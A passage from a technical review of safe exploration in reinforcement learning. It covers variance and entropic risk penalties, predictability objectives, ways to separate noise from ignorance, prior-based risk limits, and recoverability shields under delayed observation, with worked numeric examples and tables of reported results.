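| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
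| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The best weight beat ω = 0 in every game, but Jain and colleagues chose it separately for each game, and no single weight helped in all three. A weight of 0.05 lowered the Amidar score by a quarter, and a weight of 0.10 lowered the Q*bert score by 14%. The gain of 761 points in Q*bert could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 700 points if each average covers 100 plays. The gains in MsPacman and Amidar are several times their standard errors, but those standard errors do not account for differences between training runs.

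Q*bert also shows that a small spread in scores can be misleading. The agent with ω = 0.25 had by far the most consistent scores, with a standard deviation of 134, because it almost always played very badly.

It is unclear why the penalty helped in the other two games. In recordings of MsPacman, Jain and colleagues found that the cautious agent ate more of the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and survived longer. They suggest that the agent had learned where the rewards vary. But in their derivation the penalty applies only to the start of an episode, and most power pellets come much later. The agent uses one neural network for all states, so a change at the start can affect behaviour everywhere, but the agent would then be learning about ghosts only indirectly.

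### What the journal version added

The 2021 version reports the same Atari scores and describes them as averages over five training runs. Its learning curves are less impressive, with the penalty improving scores during training only marginally in MsPacman and not at all in Q*bert. Jain and colleagues conclude that penalizing the variance of TD errors may not always improve performance.

They repeated the four-room experiment with normally distributed rewards in the frozen cells and ω = 0.1, and returns were again less variable. Plots of what each option had learned showed that each avoided the frozen cells only in some areas of the grid, and that the overall policy was more sensible than any single option. This is another reason to doubt that each option learns to be safe on its own.

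A puddle world replaced CartPole as the test environment. It is a square in which the agent moves in small, noisy steps towards a corner. Leaving a point in the central puddle gives a random reward that averages 0. With ω = 0.015, the agent usually walked around the puddle. The best weights in the two papers range from 0.015 to 0.25.

Both versions suggest starting with a small ω and raising it during training, the opposite of what Gehring and Precup proposed. The two proposals have different aims. A low initial weight lets the agent explore freely and still produces a cautious final policy, which makes sense in a simulator. On a real helicopter, it would weaken the protection early in training, when the agent most needs it.

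### Penalizing the variance of the whole return

A penalty that covers only the first step can be fixed by penalizing the variance of the entire return, as Jain and colleagues did in their variance-penalized actor-critic method (VPAC), also published in 2021. VPAC estimates the return variance v(s, a) from squared TD errors, using the identity from the section on estimation, and maximizes the average of Q − ωv from the start of the episode.

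In the corridor, the return variance from cells 1, 2 and 3 is 40.3, so an agent in cell 1 already has a reason to avoid the noise. If cell 2 has a side passage that costs 2 points, the agent will take it when ω is above 2/40.3, or about 0.05. VPAC also adjusts the policy in every state the agent visits. At step t, it makes the chosen action more or less likely according to

γᵗQ(s, a) − ωγ²ᵗv(s, a).

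The variance term shrinks faster than the value term. With γ = 0.99, its weight relative to the value term falls to 37% of the original after 100 steps, so the agent is less cautious about dangers that usually arise late in an episode.

The gradient formula also does not account for how an action affects the size of the TD error one step earlier. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room B or room C. Room C gives 0 points, and in room B the agent can choose a certain 10 points or a certain 8. Choosing the 10 gives an average return of 5 with a variance of 25, and choosing the 8 gives an average of 4 with a variance of 16. An agent that maximized Q − ωv from the start would choose the 8 whenever ω was above 1/9. But inside room B both actions have a variance of 0, so VPAC's update favours the 10.

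The omission may well be an improvement, since few people would call it safe to turn down 2 guaranteed points. But it means that the algorithm doesn't always move towards the paper's stated objective, and that the paper's convergence proof doesn't cover that objective in general.

### What lower variance costs

In a four-room grid like the earlier one, VPAC avoided the frozen cells and earned about the same average return as an ordinary actor-critic agent. Its returns also varied less than those of an agent that used the older, indirect estimate of the variance. This grid is a favourable test because a longer route lowers the return very little.

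For the harder task of controlling simulated walking robots, Jain and colleagues added the penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and evaluated the trained policies over 100 episodes per run. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the variances they report.

| Robot | PPO: mean | PPO: standard deviation | VPAC: mean | VPAC: standard deviation |
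|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 400 | 1,373 | 100 |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 812 | 1,624 | 632 |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 1,100 | 2,625 | 959 |

The penalty reduced the variance of returns for all three robots, but it also reduced the mean return by 12% to 16%. For HalfCheetah, a return one standard deviation below the mean is about 1,270 with the penalty and 1,160 without it, so moderately bad episodes are better with the penalty. For Hopper the figures are about 990 and 1,130, and for Walker2d about 1,670 and 1,960, so moderately bad episodes are worse with the penalty even though returns vary less. A designer should therefore look at the low end of the returns as well as their variance.

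VPAC also has an off-policy version, which trains a cautious policy on data that a different policy collected. This could make training safer, since a trusted policy could gather the data. To correct for the difference between the policies, the method multiplies later returns by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each action. In a two-dimensional puddle world, the off-policy version again produced a policy that avoided the puddle.

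However, the penalty covers the variance of the corrected return, including the part that the correction itself creates. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the new policy always goes right, which earns 10 points. The old policy chose among four actions with equal probability. The ratio is 4 for going right and 0 for the other actions, so the corrected return is 40 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 300, while the variance of the new policy's true return is 0. A large ω would push the new policy towards the old one's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is predictable.

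### Rare disasters and lucky breaks

Variance treats good and bad surprises alike. An alternative is the entropic risk measure, which Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, use as their objective:

(1/η) log E[exp(ηG)],

where G is the return and η sets the agent's attitude to risk. If η is negative, the exponential makes very low returns count much more than high ones. If η is close to 0, the measure is approximately the mean return plus η/2 times the variance, so a small negative η acts like a variance penalty with ω = −η/2.

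Three gambles with an average of 0 show how the two measures differ. With η = −0.1 and the matching ω of 0.05, the penalties in points are:

| Gamble | Variance penalty | Entropic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +2 or −2 with equal probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| +1 usually, −99 in 1% of cases | 4.95 | 53 |
| −1 usually, +99 in 1% of cases | 4.95 | 0.90 |

A variance penalty discourages rare accidents and rare windfalls equally. The entropic measure is much closer to what most people mean by danger, but only if the reward function reflects the harm and the agent has enough data on the accident to learn from it.

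The exponentials in this method quickly become too large or too small for a computer to represent. With η = −1 and a return of −1,000, the method must compute exp(1,000), but the largest standard floating-point number is about exp(709). Granados and Pacheco train a network to estimate the exponent instead of the exponential, and they rescale and clip its updates. In a grid with a cliff, agents with a negative η took longer routes away from the edge, while agents with a positive η walked right beside it. The grid experiment stored values in a table and used no stabilization, and with η = −10 the learned values grew so extreme that the agent could not reach its destination.

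They then tested the full method on three simulated robots that could move left or right. One direction led into a region with random rewards. Over ten runs per task, the method mostly stayed out of that region and earned returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. It outperformed an earlier entropic method in every task. But the robots could earn just as much by going the other way, so the tests show that the agent could recognize noise without showing how much return it would give up to avoid it. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that training may still be unstable in some settings and that η needs tuning for each task.

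One method in the comparison penalizes reward volatility, the variance of the reward at each step. This makes the flow of rewards predictable, but not necessarily the total. If an agent always earns 10 points on one step and loses 10 on the next, its return is certain but its reward volatility is high. The penalty could suit a company that needs a steady income, but it would discourage a harmless pattern if the designer only cares about the total.

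*Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (2024) uses a related penalty for agents that act continuously instead of in separate steps. The penalty is based on quadratic variation, the limit of the sum of squared changes in a quantity as it is measured at ever shorter intervals. If a quantity rises steadily by 1 over a second, measuring it n times gives n changes of 1/n, and their squares add up to 1/n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. If it instead moves up or down at random by 1/√n each time, the squares add up to 1 for any n. Quadratic variation therefore ignores steady trends and measures noise, much as squared TD errors do when the values are exact.

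### Making the agent predictable to others

These penalties concern how well the agent's rewards or returns can be predicted, but someone walking past a robot needs to predict where it will go. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning (PARL), which trains agents to be predictable in this second sense. PARL maximizes the expected return minus a weight k times the entropy rate, which is the long-run average uncertainty about the agent's next state, given its current one.

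This is the total uncertainty H(S′|s) from the section on measures. In the example there, penalizing it would have pushed an agent with a fixed, random policy towards the fall. An agent that is still training its policy can also reduce it by learning to always go left at the reliable junction, which brings the entropy to 0 without giving up the ability to go right. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that there is always a deterministic policy that achieves the lowest possible entropy rate.

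The uncertainty in a state depends on the whole policy, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. In PARL, Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it with a quantity that depends only on the state and the action. They prove that a deterministic policy that minimizes the long-run average of this quantity also minimizes the entropy rate. The agent has to learn a model of its environment to estimate the quantity. They report much more predictable behaviour and nearly optimal rewards in several robotics and driving tasks.

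PARL is well suited to a robot that shares a corridor with people, because the random actions that many standard algorithms reward can make a robot's movements hard to anticipate. But like next-state entropy, the entropy rate does not measure how bad an outcome is, and as a long-run average it gives little weight to rare events. If a robot swerves once every 1,000 steps, with left and right equally likely, this adds only about 0.001 bits per step.

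Berseth and colleagues developed surprise minimization, which trains an agent to seek states that are predictable from its own history. The agent keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is, from the states it has visited, and its reward is the logarithm of that probability. If a robot has spent 90% of its time standing and 10% lying on the floor, standing earns −0.15 (using base-2 logarithms) and lying down earns −3.3. The robot therefore has a reason to stay upright even if nobody has written a reward for standing.

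The robot's early experience matters a great deal, however. If it begins training by falling over and spends 90% of its time on the floor, the two rewards are reversed, and getting up becomes surprising. A designer could avoid this by starting the record with examples of safe behaviour, but would need to know in advance which states are safe.

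## Using the criterion when the dynamics are unknown

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent makes large prediction errors almost everywhere, and only some of them indicate danger. Controllability measures the size of these errors but not their cause. The cause determines whether the agent should avoid a state permanently, avoid it for now, or improve its value function.

### Four sources of temporal-difference error

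Suppose a delivery robot's TD errors average 5 points in size at four places in a building, each for a different reason:

- In the workshop, forklifts cross the floor at random, so deliveries sometimes take much longer than usual. This is environment noise, and it will persist however often the robot goes there.
- The robot has been to the archive only twice, and its estimate of the archive's value is still 5 points too low. This is ignorance. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error falls to about 1.7 after ten more visits.
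- The robot recently learned a shortcut from the canteen, which makes the canteen worth 5 points more than before. The policy has changed, and the value estimate has not caught up yet.
- A trip to the lift is worth 10 points if the lift is working and 0 if it is not. Both are equally likely, and none of the robot's features shows which is the case. The robot therefore expects 5 points and is off by 5 every time, because its value function is too coarse for the task.

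The robot should avoid the workshop permanently if the delays do real harm. It should avoid the archive until someone can supervise a few visits. Nothing is wrong with the canteen, so the designer can wait for the estimate to settle or make the policy change more slowly. For the lift, the designer should improve the model by adding a feature for the indicator light, which would remove the errors.

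To tell these cases apart, a designer can fix the policy and let the robot keep learning. The errors at the archive and the canteen will shrink, while those in the workshop and at the lift will not. The designer can then compare the remaining errors with information the value function does not use, such as the lift's fault log. If the errors are mostly positive under one condition and mostly negative under another, adding a feature that distinguishes the two conditions would remove part of the error.

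The running average in C retains old errors, which makes the sources harder to separate. Suppose C for the archive has reached −5 and the robot then learns the archive's value exactly. With α′ = 0.01, C takes 69 more visits to get halfway back to 0, and a large ω will discourage the robot from making them. The robot can then end up avoiding the archive indefinitely, when it should have avoided it only temporarily.

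Griesbach and D'Eramo faced a similar problem when training an agent to seek out TD errors, because the errors changed as the agent learned. They gave their error-predicting network a "fingerprint" as input, which is a compact description of the current state of the network that makes the errors. A network that estimates C could use the same input to distinguish outdated errors from current ones.

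### An untried action looks perfectly controllable

García and Fernández's main objection to methods like Gehring and Precup's is that the agent has to learn its risk estimate from the experiences that the estimate is meant to prevent. This problem is most serious during the cold start, when learning has just begun and the estimate is based on little or no data.

If C starts at 0, an action that the agent has never tried looks perfectly controllable. On a slippery patch like the one in the corridor example, the true controllability is −5.5, but with α′ = 0.01, C is only −0.53 on average after 10 visits. An agent with ω = 1 therefore subtracts about 0.5 when it should subtract 5.5.

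The comparison with familiar actions is even more misleading. If another action has a true controllability of −2 and the agent has taken it 100 times, its estimate is about −1.27, so the bonus favours the untried action on the slippery patch. Early in training, a positive ω can therefore push the agent towards actions it knows nothing about, the opposite of what the designer wanted. Features reduce the problem if they let the agent generalize from similar situations. But if the agent keeps separate weights for each action, an action it has never taken has a C of 0 everywhere.

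Part of the delay is avoidable. After 10 visits to the patch, the average size of the observed errors is within about 1 point of 5.5 in most runs, but the low learning rate gives those observations little weight. The agent can correct for this by counting its visits, n, and dividing C by 1 − (1 − α′)ⁿ, the share of the running average that comes from observed errors. After 10 visits this share is 0.096, so the correction changes C from −0.53 to about −5.5.

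The correction also gives full weight to early errors that come from ignorance. This makes the agent more cautious at first, which is reasonable in a dangerous task. However, it doesn't help with actions the agent has never tried, which need information from another source.

### Pessimistic values, demonstrations and simulators

The simplest source is a pessimistic guess: the designer could start every C at −11, the worst possible error on the slippery patch. All untried actions would then look dangerous, including harmless ones. With α′ = 0.01, a harmless action would need 239 visits before its estimate came within 1 point of 0, and the agent would have little reason to make those visits.

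A better version treats the guess as a small number of imaginary visits. If the agent starts as though it had already seen five errors of size 11, the estimate for a harmless action is −11 before the first visit, −3.7 after 10 visits and −1 after 50. The estimate for the patch is about −7.3 after 10 visits. The designer can choose the number of imaginary visits based on how much evidence should be needed to override the initial guess.

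Demonstrations provide real data without requiring the agent to explore. For instance, a helicopter agent can learn initial values and TD errors from a recording of a human pilot before it flies. García and Fernández report that the winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began its search with neural networks that copied error-free teacher policies. But they note that the teacher's skill limits how well the agent can learn, and that it is unclear how the agent should act in situations the teacher never encountered. They also warn that exploration after initial training can still lead to catastrophic states.

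Because C depends on the policy, the recording shows only how predictable the flight was for the pilot. A good pilot also rarely enters dangerous situations, so the agent lacks data on the situations it needs to be warned about. Demonstrations therefore work best alongside pessimistic values for everything they do not cover.

A simulator can also cover dangerous situations, but the resulting estimates won't include any noise the simulator leaves out, such as gusts of wind. The designer can add more noise than the real environment probably has, but the agent will then be too cautious until it has real data.

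A teacher who can take over during training offers the most direct protection. In García and Fernández's method, the agent stores situations it has experienced. If the current situation is too far from the nearest stored one, the teacher chooses the action. They concede that by then it may be too late, so a later version makes the teacher gradually more likely to intervene as the agent approaches unfamiliar situations.

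Their survey suggests combining this kind of help with risk-directed exploration. The teacher would protect the agent in unfamiliar states, where C has no data, and C would warn the agent about familiar but noisy ones. This is probably the best answer to the cold start when a competent teacher is available. In the survey's example, the agent calls the teacher when C is above a threshold, but a high C means that the agent's predictions are good, so it should ask for help when C is below the threshold instead.

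### Law's comparison of given and learned models

How much would it help if the agent knew the environment's dynamics from the beginning? Law's thesis tested this directly, although with a different measure of risk. Law defined the risk of an action as

Risk(s, a) = λH(S′|s, a) − (1 − λ)E[r|s, a] / max |E[r|s, b]|,

where H is the next-state entropy, E[r|s, a] is the expected immediate reward, and the maximum is over all actions b available in the state. The weight λ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. (García and Fernández describe the reward term as the expected return, but the thesis uses the immediate reward.)

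The agent combines the risk with the action value to get a risk-adjusted utility:

U(s, a) = p(1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p)Q(s, a).

The agent ignores risk when p = 0 and considers only risk when p = 1. It uses U as the score in Boltzmann exploration. As in Gehring and Precup's later method, risk does not enter the value update.

One of the formula's two weaknesses is that dividing by the largest expected reward in the state removes information about how dangerous the state is. If one action risks a fall with a reward of −1 and the others always earn 0, the reward term for that action is −1 whether the chance of a fall is 1% or 50%. The term can therefore be used to compare actions within a state, but not to tell whether one state is much more dangerous than another.

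Raising p also makes the agent choose more randomly, because the factor 1 − p shrinks the differences in value between actions. Suppose two actions have the same risk and their values differ by 0.1. At the temperature of 0.05 that Law used, the agent takes the worse action 12% of the time with p = 0 but 31% of the time with p = 0.6. Multiplying the temperature by 1 − p would fix this. Law noticed that bad actions became more likely and suggested that the safety term was raising the utility of every action, but adding the same amount to every action leaves Boltzmann probabilities unchanged.

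Law tested the method in two 20×20 grids, each with a goal worth 1 point and cliffs worth −1. A move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise took the agent to a cell beside its intended destination. In the "far-away-cliff world", a short, clear path led to the goal. In the "close-by-cliff world", the cliff was near the route, so a slip was much more likely to be fatal. The agents calculated risk over two steps, which gave them some warning before they reached the edge. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each.

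Some agents received the true transition probabilities and rewards at the start. In the close-by-cliff world, those with an intermediate p did better than ordinary Boltzmann exploration from the first episodes. With p = 1, the agent had no incentive to reach the goal. It wandered for about 40,000 steps per episode and fell off the cliff in about 70% of episodes.

Other agents had to learn the model as they trained. In the close-by-cliff world, where a warning mattered most, Sarsa agents that learned the model needed twice as many episodes to reach the same training score as those given it, and their final policies were significantly worse. These policies could even be worse than those of an agent that ignored risk. With Q-learning the loss was smaller, and the cautious agents still did better than the agent that ignored risk. They also did better in the far-away-cliff world, whether or not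 they had to learn the model.

The reward term probably explains most of this difference. Slips were equally likely everywhere in these grids, so entropy hardly varied between actions. To see the effect of entropy, Law had to build a separate grid with a slippery region, and an agent with λ = 1 kept much further from that region than one with λ = 0. In the cliff worlds, the given model helped mainly because it contained the location of every cliff within two steps. An agent with a learned model discovers a cliff only by falling off it.

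Learned entropy is also unreliable at first. After one try, the agent has seen only one outcome, so the estimated entropy is 0. If a move succeeds 80% of the time, the estimate still has a 33% chance of being 0 after five tries.

However, Law's learned models were most accurate at intermediate values of p, which favours some caution. Law suggests that agents with p = 0 collected less data because they fell off the cliff sooner, while agents with p = 1 kept returning to the same states. Moderate caution kept the agent alive long enough to learn more, as Gehring and Precup also argued.

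### Separating noise from ignorance

An agent that can tell noise from ignorance can avoid noisy places permanently and unfamiliar ones only until it has enough data. One way to do this is to train several models of the environment and compare their predictions. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, trained each model on a different subset of the agent's experience and measured disagreement as

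H(average prediction) − average H(individual prediction),

where H is again entropy.

Suppose two models predict whether the agent will end up in x or y. If both predict a 50% chance of each, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0 and all the uncertainty is noise. If one model gives x a probability of 1 and the other gives y a probability of 1, the average prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of 0. The disagreement is then 1 bit, and all the uncertainty is ignorance. The formula has the same form as information gain in the section on measures, with the choice of model in place of the choice of action.

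The MAX algorithm plans routes to places where its models disagree. The main test was a chain of 50 states in which the agent could move left or right, but the effects of the two actions were swapped in about half of the states. MAX had tried every possible transition after about 15 episodes, whereas two methods based on optimism had tried only 40% after 60 episodes. This comparison favours MAX somewhat, since the other two methods also tried to earn rewards.

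The tests with noise are more relevant to safety. When Shyam and colleagues added a state with random outcomes to the chain, MAX still explored the transitions, but more slowly. In two simulated robot tasks with noisy movements, an agent that sought out large prediction errors did poorly, which they attribute to the noise. These results suggest that disagreement separates the two kinds of uncertainty better than the size of the errors. They don't show that a robot would be safer, because MAX seeks out transitions it can't yet predict and the tests did not measure accidents.

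A cautious designer could instead use the same models to apply a permanent penalty for average entropy and a gradually decreasing penalty for disagreement. An important weakness of this approach is that disagreement can be 0 in a place the agent knows nothing about. For example, if none of the models was trained on data from wet floors, all of them may predict that a wet floor behaves like a dry one.

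The same approach can work without a model of the environment. The agent keeps several value functions and calculates the TD error of each one on the same transition. If a lucky reward produces an error of +5 for all of them, the errors probably come from noise. If the errors are +5, −1 and +2, at least some of the value functions must be wrong. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties As A Signal For Exploration* (Flennerhag, Wang and Sprechmann, 2020) uses a distribution over TD errors in this way to estimate uncertainty about values. Comparing TD errors is probably the easiest addition to Gehring and Precup's method, which already uses them, but every extra value function adds computation.

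Noise also affects how much the agent can learn from a single try. Suppose the agent's uncertainty about an action's value and the noise in each outcome both follow normal distributions, and the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, one try provides about 1.16 bits of information about the value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, one try provides only 0.028 bits, about 1/41 as much.

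Information-directed sampling uses this difference. It chooses the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected loss to expected information, so the agent takes an action with a high expected loss only if it expects to learn a lot from it. *Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikolov, Kirschner and colleagues, 2018) approximates this rule for deep Q-learning, accounting for both uncertainty about the values and noise that varies between states. It reports a significant improvement over other exploration methods on Atari games. To make the rule useful for safety, a designer would have to include the harm from an accident in the expected loss.

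### A limit on risk that relaxes with experience

*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) applies the distinction to safety. The agent counts how often each action has led to each possible next state, starting from imaginary counts called a prior. In a grid where a move can have five outcomes, a prior might assign 12 imaginary counts to the intended outcome and 1 to each of the others. The agent then estimates a 75% chance of the intended outcome and a 6.25% chance of each of the others. After 84 successful moves, these estimates become 96% and 1%.

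From the counts, the agent calculates the expected risk of an action, which is the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps if it acts as safely as it can afterwards. It also calculates the variance of this estimate, V, which reflects how little data it has. It allows the action only if

expected risk + √(Vc / (1 − c))

is below a limit that the designer sets. Here c is the confidence the agent requires, and it falls towards 0 as the agent visits the state more often. If no action meets the limit, the agent takes one with the lowest expected risk.

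Suppose the limit is 1%, and an action has an expected risk of 0.5% with a standard deviation of 1%. With c = 0.9, the total is 3.5%, so the agent rejects the action. With c = 0.5, the total is 1.5%, which is still too high. Once c falls below 0.2, the total drops below 1% and the agent may try the action. The penalty for ignorance shrinks as the agent collects data and requires less confidence, but the danger from noise remains in the expected risk.

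Mitta and colleagues tested this on a slippery bridge in a 20×20 grid. A move succeeded 96% of the time, and the agent could recognize unsafe cells up to two steps away. The table shows averages over ten agents, each with five actions. A failure means the agent entered an unsafe cell, which ended the episode.

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: all outcomes equally likely | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
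| Flat | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak: 75% success | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate: 96% success | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | None | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

The comparison with Q-learning exaggerates the value of the prior, because the Q-learning agent also could not recognize unsafe cells before entering them. The agent with a flat prior and a 33% limit is a fairer baseline, and it failed in 11% of episodes, compared with 66% for Q-learning. Adding information about how moves usually work reduced failures much further.

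The weak prior led to fewer failures than the accurate one at the same limit because it overestimated the chance of slipping, so the agent kept an extra cell between itself and the unsafe area. But an inaccurate prior doesn't reliably provide this margin. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, agents with the weak prior and a 1% limit crossed only 17.6 times in 500 episodes and failed 14.5 times, while agents with the accurate prior and a 0.33% limit crossed 430 times and failed 2.2 times. It therefore seems better to use the most accurate prior available and get the margin from a stricter limit.

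A second test used a version of Pacman with about ten times as many states. A single agent that looked two steps ahead was caught by the ghost in 77 of 311 episodes, and one that looked three steps ahead was caught in 68 of 275. Q-learning failed in all 1,500 of its episodes. The method helped a lot, but a failure rate of about 25% would be unacceptable on a real robot.

This approach also requires more information than controllability does, because the agent has to recognize nearby unsafe states. That may be realistic for a robot that can detect obstacles, but not for one whose designer cannot list the dangers. Without labels for unsafe states, a designer could still use the same kind of limit with C by requiring more evidence of small TD errors for actions the agent has rarely tried.

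### Avoiding the unknown prevents learning about it

An agent that avoids anything unfamiliar cannot learn whether its caution is justified. With the flat prior and a 1% limit, when an agent first reached a cell near an unsafe one, every action looked too risky, so it picked one at random. If it stayed where it was and nothing bad followed, staying looked safest from then on, and the agent chose it every time, leaving only when it slipped.

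Requiring less confidence over time could not solve this, because it removes the extra penalty for ignorance, but under the flat prior the expected risk was already above the limit. Mitta and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants safety guarantees during learning must accept that the agent may never explore some states.

Law accepts the same trade-off but adds that caution can be fatal. If a cliff separates an agent from its only food, the agent will starve unless it approaches the cliff. Law describes an experiment in which yellow-eyed juncos, which are small birds, could choose between a feeder that always gave three seeds and one that gave either none or six. At 19°C the birds preferred the certain three seeds. At 1°C, when three seeds were not enough to live on, they preferred the variable feeder.

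Exploring without caution can also prevent learning. Loxley and Sommer studied agents that choose whichever action they expect to yield the most information about the environment. (They call an environment controllable if the agent's actions can steer it, not if its outcomes are predictable.) Their simplest example has two states. In the first, one action moves the agent permanently to the second state, and the other leaves it where it is. An agent that considered only the next step took the irreversible action immediately, so it could never learn what the other action did in the first state. Even random exploration did better, because it stayed in the first state slightly longer on average.

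An agent that planned ahead tried the harmless action for the first six steps and only then moved on. Loxley and Sommer repeated the comparison with 98 more states, then used each agent's learned model to solve a task in which the best choice was to leave state one immediately. Leaving carried a penalty of 2 points, while staying carried a penalty of 1 point per step. The model of the agent that planned ahead led to leaving, for a total penalty of 2. The models from the other three exploration methods led to staying forever, for a discounted penalty of 100. An agent that has never tried the action that keeps it in state one may expect that action to lead elsewhere, for a total penalty of about 1 point.

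The lesson for safe exploration is to try reversible actions before irreversible ones. However, the agent that planned ahead could test its plans in a simulator that sampled from the true environment. A robot without such a simulator has to plan with its own uncertain model, which is least reliable for actions the robot has never tried.

Staged exploration is a compromise in which the agent starts in a region that a teacher, a prior or earlier data suggests is safe, and adds a few unfamiliar actions at a time. Law describes an early version by Geibel from 2001. The agent first learns a policy with nearly the lowest possible risk of reaching a fatal state, then gradually gives reward more weight until the number of states with an acceptable risk begins to fall. In 2002, Neuneier and Mihatsch suggested the opposite order, in which the agent acts with little caution until it has learned its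 task and with more afterwards. That order, like a small initial ω in Safe Option-Critic, suits a simulator better than a real robot.

A designer can also limit the total risk from trying unfamiliar actions. If each first try has a 1% chance of causing an accident and the designer accepts a total risk of 10%, the agent can try ten such actions. It should choose actions that it can undo, whose results apply to many similar situations, and that could lead to a much better route. If none of the remaining unfamiliar actions is likely to lead to a better route, the agent has little reason to try them, and the designer can leave those parts of the environment unexplored.

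## Testing whether the agent can still keep itself safe

A recoverability test checks whether the agent can still avoid unsafe states. The result doesn't depend on rewards, and a designer can turn it into a hard limit on what the agent may do. However, someone has to define the unsafe states first. A preference for small TD errors doesn't guarantee safety, because a large enough reward outweighs any penalty for large errors, and an agent that is certain to crash can have TD errors of 0.

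### Unsafe, irrecoverable and indefinitely safe states

*Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) divides states into three groups. The designer specifies the unsafe states, such as those in which a car is touching an obstacle. A state is irrecoverable if it is not yet unsafe but the agent will enter an unsafe state whatever it does. All other states are indefinitely safe, which means that at least one policy keeps the agent out of unsafe states forever.

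Their example of an irrecoverable state is a fast car on a slippery road that will hit an obstacle even if the driver brakes as hard as possible. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the obstacle is 100 metres away. On a dry road, where the brakes might slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres to stop. On ice, where they might slow it by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres, so the crash is already unavoidable. At half the speed, it would need only 50 metres on the same ice. The car's safety therefore depends on its position, its speed and the road surface, so the state has to include all three.

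If the designer has a model of the environment, a program can work backwards to find the indefinitely safe states. It starts with all states except the unsafe ones, removes those from which no action leads to a state in the set, and repeats until no more states can be removed.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a line of six cells, and cell 6 is a pit. In cells 1 to 3 it can stay or move one cell in either direction, except that a wall stops it from moving left from cell 1. Cells 4 and 5 are a steep icy slope. In cell 4 the robot can only choose whether to slide one cell or two, and from cell 5 it always slides into the pit.

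- The program starts with cells 1 to 5.
- In the first pass it removes cell 5, which leads only to the pit. Cell 4 remains, because the robot could slide from there to cell 5.
- In the second pass it removes cell 4, because cell 5 is no longer in the set.
- In the third pass it removes nothing, because the robot can stay in any of the three remaining cells.

The robot can therefore stay safe indefinitely in cells 1 to 3, as long as it never moves right from cell 3. Measuring predictability or influence would not have shown this. Nothing in this environment is random, so with exact values and no exploration, controllability is 0 in every cell. In cell 4 the robot has up to 1 bit of influence, because it can choose between two outcomes, but both lead to the pit.

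If outcomes are uncertain, the program can prepare for the worst case by allowing an action only if all its possible outcomes are in the safe set. Suppose wind sometimes pushes the robot one cell to the right of where its action would take it. In cell 3 it must now move left, because staying might take it to cell 4. In cell 2 it can still stay or move left. This calculation treats a push that happens once in a million steps the same as one that happens every other step.

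A designer can combine recoverability and controllability by first removing the actions that leave the safe set and then letting the agent choose the remaining action with the highest Q + ωC. The filter covers the dangers the designer has listed, and the penalty may help with some of the others.

### When observations arrive late

The backward calculation assumes that the agent knows its current state, but sensing and computing take time. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), extends the calculation to agents that only observe the state they were in some steps ago. Such an agent knows which actions it has chosen since then, but not what else has happened.

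Suppose a robot is on a walkway of five cells with a drop at each end. At every step it can stay or move one cell, and then a gust may push it one cell in either direction. With no delay, the robot could be in any of three cells after its next action and the next gust. With a delay of one step, it also hasn't seen the effect of the previous gust, so it could be in any of five cells. It can still stay on the walkway if its planned actions aim for the middle. With a delay of two steps, it could be in any of seven cells, so no plan is certain to keep it on the walkway.

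The thesis defines the controllability value of a state as the largest delay at which some sequence of planned actions still leaves the agent a safe next action. The value is −1 if the agent cannot stay safe from that state even without a delay. Every cell of the walkway has a value of 1, which would rise to 2 if the walkway had seven cells. Without gusts, the delay would not matter, because the robot could work out its position from its own actions. Predictability contributes to safety here because the robot can tolerate a longer delay in a less variable environment.

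Cano Córdoba uses these values in shields that block unsafe actions. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely but replaces unsafe choices, so the designer needs a rule for picking the replacement. One rule is to pick the safe action with the highest average controllability value across the states the agent might end up in, treating every possible sequence of moves as equally likely.

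The thesis illustrates this rule with a grid of 7 by 9 cells, two of them forbidden, where the environment can also move the robot after each of its actions. The delay is one step, and the robot was last seen directly to the left of a forbidden cell and has since moved up. Only two next actions are safe: left, with an average controllability value of 2.85, and up, with 2.81. If the agent tries to stay, go down or go right, the shield sends it left because that action has the higher value.

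A simpler rule is to maximize robustness, which is the fewest steps in which the agent could reach a state where it can no longer guarantee its safety. In the same situation, this rule sends the robot up. Cano Córdoba proves that a state can score high on either measure and low on the other. For example, on a walkway without wind, a robot next to the drop has a robustness of 1 but can tolerate any delay.

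The thesis compares the shields in a larger grid with dead ends, where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. The shields have to prevent collisions with the child. The table shows averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

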